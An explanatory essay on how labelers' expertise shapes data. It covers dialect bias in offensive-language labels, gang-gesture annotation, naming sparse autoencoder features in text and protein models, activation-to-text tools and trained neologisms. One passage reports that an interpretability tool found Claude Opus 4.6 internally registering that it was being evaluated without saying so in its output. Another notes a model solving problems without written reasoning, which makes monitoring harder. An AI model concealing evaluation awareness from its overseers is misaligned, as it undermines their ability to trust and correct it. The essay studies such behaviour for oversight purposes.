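People who label abusive language can be wrong because they don't know the dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets labeled by crowd workers. They used software to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the collection of about 25,000 tweets, and with the label "abusive" at 0.35 in the collection of about 100,000.

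The correlation alone doesn't prove that the workers were wrong. The tweets in African American English could have been more offensive, for example because of how researchers collected them. The smaller collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database. But words that sound rude to outsiders can be harmless in the dialect. "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday", yet a widely used toxicity detector rated the first sentence 95% toxic and the second 6%.

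Classifiers trained on the workers' labels made the difference worse. In the smaller collection, among tweets the workers had labeled inoffensive, the classifier called 46% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9% of those in English associated with white speakers. These errors added to the workers' own bias. The classifier's overall accuracy was nevertheless higher for African American English (94% against 88%), presumably because the workers had labeled most of those tweets offensive. Comparing only accuracy would therefore suggest that the classifier worked better on the dialect.

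Sap and colleagues then tested whether information about dialect changes the labels. They collected five ratings of each of 1,351 tweets from three separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. The table shows the results for tweets in African American English.

| What the workers were told | Said the tweet could offend someone |
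|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.5% |
| The tweet's dialect | 33.1% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% |

This is good evidence that what labelers know affects their labels, since the tweets were the same and only the information changed. It doesn't show that the workers understood the tweets any better. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. In 2016, Zeerak Waseem had also found that amateurs were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to call a tweet hate speech.

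### Community members and graduate students

Outsiders can also miss aggression. *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared two pairs of labelers on 1,851 tweets that contained images. The tweets came from 173 users in Chicago, most of them young people with ties to gangs. A violence prevention organization had recommended one pair, a member of the local community and an outreach worker, as experts. The other pair were social work students trained for the task. All four marked whether each tweet showed aggression, loss (such as grief for a friend) or substance use.

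| | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets marked by the community experts | 23.6% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| Tweets marked by the students | 6.7% | 18.0% | 12.6% |
| Correlation between the two experts | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Correlation between the two students | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between experts and students | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The experts and students agreed well on loss and substance use but not on aggression. In about 95% of their disagreements about aggression, the experts had marked it and the students hadn't. These figures imply that the students marked only about a quarter of the tweets in which the experts saw aggression.

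Hand gestures explain much of the difference. The experts knew which gestures belonged to which gang, and could tell a sign made to show membership from one made to insult a rival gang. The students weren't significantly more likely to label a tweet as aggressive when its image included a hand gesture. Patton and colleagues conclude that adding more non-experts probably wouldn't have revealed the connection between gestures and aggression. The experts also recognized a handmade card as one sent from prison, and a set of drawn faces as local rappers who had been killed.

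The groups differed in more than knowledge. The researchers deliberately gave the experts no definitions of the three categories, while the students learned a detailed procedure. Patton and colleagues also suggest that the experts may have marked doubtful cases because overlooking a threat could lead to the death of someone they knew, and that the students may have held back to avoid reinforcing a stereotype. With only two people in each group, personal habits matter too. The experts also admitted to choosing the wrong category by accident in some cases.

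The two studies are consistent, because in both, people judged by what looks aggressive to an outsider. The crowd workers didn't know that the rude words they saw were harmless, and the students didn't know that the gestures they saw were insults. So nobody can correct for outsiders' labels simply by assuming that outsiders mark too much or too little.

Combining labels by majority vote can remove what the insiders contributed. In *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018) found that at least one person marked aggression in 457 of the same tweets, but a majority did in only 185. For loss, the numbers were much closer, at 397 and 308. If both experts see a threat in a gesture and both students don't, there is no majority for aggression. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) makes the same general point about labels for subjective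 tasks, but adds that people who disagree with the majority aren't always better informed.

When experts are scarce, researchers could predict which tweets experts and other labelers will disagree on, and send those to experts first. Patton and colleagues trained a simple model to predict this disagreement from nine things marked in the tweets' images, such as handguns and tattoos. After 50 tweets, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.55, compared with a baseline of about 0.25. But the list of nine things was incomplete, as it omitted handmade cards and particular people.

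### What a probe would learn from these labels

Sap, Patton and their colleagues studied labels and classifiers, not probes of a language model's activations, so any consequence for probes is an inference. The simplest kind of concept vector shows how it could happen. Suppose tweets in a certain dialect make up 60% of the examples labeled "offensive" and 20% of the others. If the effects of dialect and offensiveness on the activations simply add up, then

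concept vector = offensiveness part + (0.6 − 0.2) × dialect part,

where the dialect part is the average difference in activations between tweets in the dialect and other tweets. The probe would give higher scores to harmless tweets in the dialect, and it would look accurate as long as the same labelers supplied the test labels. A more careful fitting method wouldn't necessarily help, because dialect really does predict such labels. Conversely, a probe trained on the students' labels for aggression would probably ignore hand gestures, even if the network could tell the gangs' signs apart.

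Researchers could adapt the earlier test for novices and experts to the ratings that Sap and colleagues collected, training a separate probe on each of the three groups' ratings. They could then use the probes to score pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in general American English. If information about dialect improves the concept as well as the labels, the two informed groups' probes should show a smaller difference between the scores in each pair. The Chicago tweets would be harder to use because Blandfort and colleagues withheld the original posts to protect the young people who wrote them.

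## Features found first and named afterwards

A sparse autoencoder trains without labels, so labelers who misread a dialect or a gang sign can't affect which features it finds. But the features are only numbered, so a person or a language model still has to work out what each one responds to and describe it, and gaps in their expertise or vocabulary can limit that description.

### How a feature gets its name

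Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline in which language models do the naming. One of their examples is a feature that is active in phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat". The pipeline has three steps:

1. Run the model over 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and record where each feature is active.
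2. Give another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, with the active words marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to a scoring model, along with new snippets, and ask which of them activate the feature.

Llama's description of the example begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return". This is roughly right, but one of the snippets it was based on is "a return of responsibility", where "return" is a noun.

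In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues scored each description on 100 active and 100 inactive snippets, so guessing would get about half right. One test is to judge whether a whole snippet activates the feature. Another is to judge whether the right words are marked. Scores on the second test agreed better with people's ratings of 81 descriptions (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.59 for the first).

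A high score doesn't guarantee a precise name. Suppose a feature responds only to reddish brown, and a labeler who doesn't know the word "rufous" describes it as "color words". In a test on 100 active and 100 inactive snippets, the description fits all the active ones. If 5 of the inactive ones mention some other color, the description still gets 195 of 200 right, or 97.5%. But according to Paulo and colleagues, a feature is typically active in less than 0.01% of contexts. In a million snippets, the feature would then be active in fewer than 100, but the description would fit about 50,000. A harder test would use inactive snippets that all mention other colors. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive examples needs work.

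The choice of active examples also affects the descriptions. When Llama was given only the snippets that activated a feature most strongly, its descriptions were concise and specific but often didn't cover the weaker cases. When it was given snippets from the whole range of activation, some descriptions became too broad. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had already discussed the concern that scoring a description on a mixture of the strongest snippets and random ones makes the task too easy, but also noted that small random samples make descriptions look worse than they are.

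The collection of texts can determine whether a feature gets a name. In a large autoencoder for the model Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features were never active in the 10 million tokens, so nobody could have described them. With texts closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% were inactive.

A feature may have a simple meaning even if its description scores poorly. Paulo and colleagues found one with no simple pattern in the texts that activate it, and its description scored only 0.6. But when they activated the feature artificially, the model produced words related to reputation. A researcher who looked only at the texts would have called the feature uninterpretable. Across many features, those with low scores on the usual tests were slightly easier to explain by their effects.

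Agreement between labelers doesn't show that they had the knowledge to recognize a feature, either. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) had people and GPT-4o rate 100 features, with "undiscernible" as one of the options, and their scores were mostly close. But if the people and GPT-4o lack the same knowledge, they will give up on the same features. Even the strongest of the players who rated Leela's chess features might have given up on some for this reason.

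On general text, language models seem to name features about as well as people do. Paulo and colleagues found that Llama's descriptions scored about the same as a person's, and that a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't do much better. Naming is also cheap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the same pipeline to describe 540 features for about $5 and score the descriptions for another $45. But naming features on general text mostly requires general knowledge, so these results don't show how well language models name specialist features.

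### Protein features and a database with gaps

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids much as other language models predict words. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the six layers of a small version of one such model, ESM-2. Each autoencoder split 320 activations into 10,240 features. Simon and Zou then compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated database that marks, for example, where a protein binds a metal.

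For each feature and concept, they calculated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that have the label. Recall is the share of labeled regions that contain at least one active position. A feature matched a concept if F1 was above 0.5 in each of two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

Recall had to be measured by region instead of by position because many of the database's labels are coarse. One feature is active at just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It was active in all 45 such domains in the test set and nowhere else. Measured by position, its recall would have been 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02, so it would have seemed to match the label poorly.

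In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the 320 original neurons. A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309 features. The features covered up to 143 concepts, compared with 15 for the neurons. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders, no feature matched a biological concept, although hundreds still responded to particular amino acids.

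Even in the best layer, about three quarters of the features matched no Swiss-Prot annotation, and across the layers less than 20% had a match. Some of the unmatched features may be noise, and others may have narrowly missed the cut-off, but some have a meaning that the database lacks. One responds to a hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that biologists have named but that had no annotation in Swiss-Prot. Other lists are much shorter. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, a standard database of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams et al., 2025) treats features that predict a protein's properties but have no known function as possible signs of unknown mechanisms.

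Matching a feature to a database label can also give it the wrong name. Three features in one group matched the label for the barrel-shaped part of one family of receptors. One of them responds to almost nothing else, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two scored 0.793 and 0.611, but they respond to barrel shapes in many kinds of protein, so the label is too narrow for them.

Simon and Zou also used the features to find gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature is active on a single amino acid in a pattern called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for the remaining protein, so Swiss-Prot was almost certainly missing the label. A second feature revealed a missing label for a region found in certain protein-cutting enzymes, which other databases confirmed. A third suggests where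 some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but nobody has confirmed that yet.

A practical way to detect incomplete labels is to take a feature that matches a concept almost perfectly, list the few unlabeled cases where it is strongly active, and check them against another source. McGrath and colleagues learned something similar from their probe's largest errors in chess. However, Simon and Zou give examples but no success rate, and in the two confirmed cases Swiss-Prot already had the category and lacked only the instance. If the category itself were missing, researchers would have no near-perfect match to start from, and other databases might not have it either.

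To go beyond the fixed list of database concepts, Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features. For each feature, they gave Claude the Swiss-Prot entries of about 40 proteins, including free text, and how strongly each protein activated the feature. Claude then used its description to predict the feature's highest activation in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and true values was 0.72. Features that matched a database concept well were hardly easier to describe than the others (a correlation of 0.11), which suggests that free text helps describe features that match the fixed list poorly.

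However, Claude also had the Swiss-Prot entries when it made the predictions, so anything the curators left out was missing from both steps. It predicted only one value per protein, so a description could do well by naming a family of proteins without identifying the part that matters. The prediction was less accurate for the beta helix feature, which appears in proteins with many different functions. No biologist described the same features, so the experiment doesn't show whether a specialist would have done better. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of small antibodies, still relied heavily on experts to find out what individual features mean.

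In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) extended the search to more than 20 annotation sources and compared the three-dimensional shapes of the regions where a feature is active. If the shapes are similar, the feature probably responds to something real, even if no database has a word for it.

### Tools that turn activations into text

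Some newer tools skip the numbered features and translate activations directly into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the language model under study. One copy, V, turns a list of activations z into a description, V(z). The other, R, is trained to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training uses no list of concepts or labeled examples. It adjusts both copies to make R(V(z)) as close to z as possible, so the description has to contain as much information about z as V can put into words.

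The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested. They revealed, for example, a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers also used the tool to find cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. They supported these findings with other methods.

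But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, with no explicit reward for descriptions that are understandable or faithful. Since V and R start as copies of the same model, they might come to use a word in a shared sense that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads a human reader.

The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that reads activations out as single tokens. It estimates how small changes in a layer's activations affect later parts of the network, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding groups of activations that gave poor results and by filtering out spurious tokens. The filter makes the output easier to read, but it could remove a token that looks meaningless only because the model's concept is unfamiliar. A concept without its own token can appear only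 as a combination of other tokens.

Tools that read activations matter more when models write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could help AI safety within about 18 months. One reason is that the company's model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only a model's output may miss more. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Translations of activations also become harder to check, because there is less written reasoning to compare them with.

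### New words for machine concepts

All these methods use existing words to describe what they find. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that existing words aren't enough. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they think familiar names hide the difference. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron", which makes it easy to assume that it measures exactly what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind people to check what the neuron measures. It would also be shorter than a full description and could combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat".

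Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim added new words to Gemma's vocabulary, each meant to express a particular concept. A model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. They put a new word into prompts and adjusted only its embedding until the model favored responses that fitted the concept over responses that didn't. Because they changed nothing else, the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

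Gemma never met the length requirement on the test questions when requests for answers of 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words used the word "ensure", but many of its answers did when one new word replaced it.

Another new word was meant to make repeated answers more varied. To test it, the researchers had Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guesses would find the right number within ten tries 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance. The word greatly improved its chances.

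In both experiments, people taught the model a human concept. Only a third experiment tried to learn a concept from the model. Gemma rated several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-rated answers. When they asked for "extremely" good answers in this new sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. One of the "extremely" good answers was effusive, and one of the opposite kind was a refusal. This reveals something about which answers Gemma rates highly, but people could have learned the same thing by reading its ratings.

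### Asking a model what its new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, later trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers and flattery, in a newer version of Gemma. They then asked the model to explain each word by giving synonyms and answering twelve questions about it. Another model condensed the answers into a description. To check each explanation, the researchers put it into a prompt in place of the new word.

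The table shows how far each version moved the model from its normal behavior (0%) to that of the training examples (100%).

| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
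| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions did well, considering that nobody had trained the model to describe the words. But a description can pass this test without meaning the same thing as the word. The one for wrong answers told the model to reply with a randomly chosen word or "a random string of characters", which would be wrong but isn't the same concept as a wrong answer. Its 127% corresponds to about 9.3 on a scale of wrongness from 1 to 10, on which the training examples averaged 7.6.

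Some synonyms worked even though people would never have chosen them. Gemma generated "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on single-sentence answers. The researchers first took this for a failure, but asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a recipe for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4 on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the work, asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone.

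Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They are a problem for any method in which one language model writes a description and another scores it. If the description of a feature contained a word like "lack", the scoring model might predict the feature's activations well even though the description misled a human reader. Researchers therefore need to check high scores with human readers, as Paulo and colleagues did for 81 descriptions. According to the summary, nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

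One objection to new words is that combinations of existing words may be enough. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that any concept might be described at length, but consider such descriptions too cumbersome for regular use. The table gives the objection some support, since the longer description did at least as well as the new word for four of the seven concepts. But all seven already have ordinary names, so they are the easiest cases for existing words.

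The later study also included a concept without an everyday name: answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Prompts with the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts with five examples instead. The researchers didn't try a written description, so a good one might have worked as well.

The other objection is that people may be unable to learn what a new word means. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. They argue that a useful new word has to name a concept just beyond what its users already know, and they cite the chess grandmasters whom Schut and colleagues taught. They also reject the hope that larger models will come to share our concepts, because a machine that surpasses people at a task probably has more concepts that people lack.

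If they are right about what makes a word learnable, the same word could be useful to an expert and meaningless to a novice. None of their experiments taught people a new word. Researchers could teach one to experts and novices by showing them pairs of answers, one that fits the word and one that doesn't, and then test them by asking them to sort new pairs without a definition.
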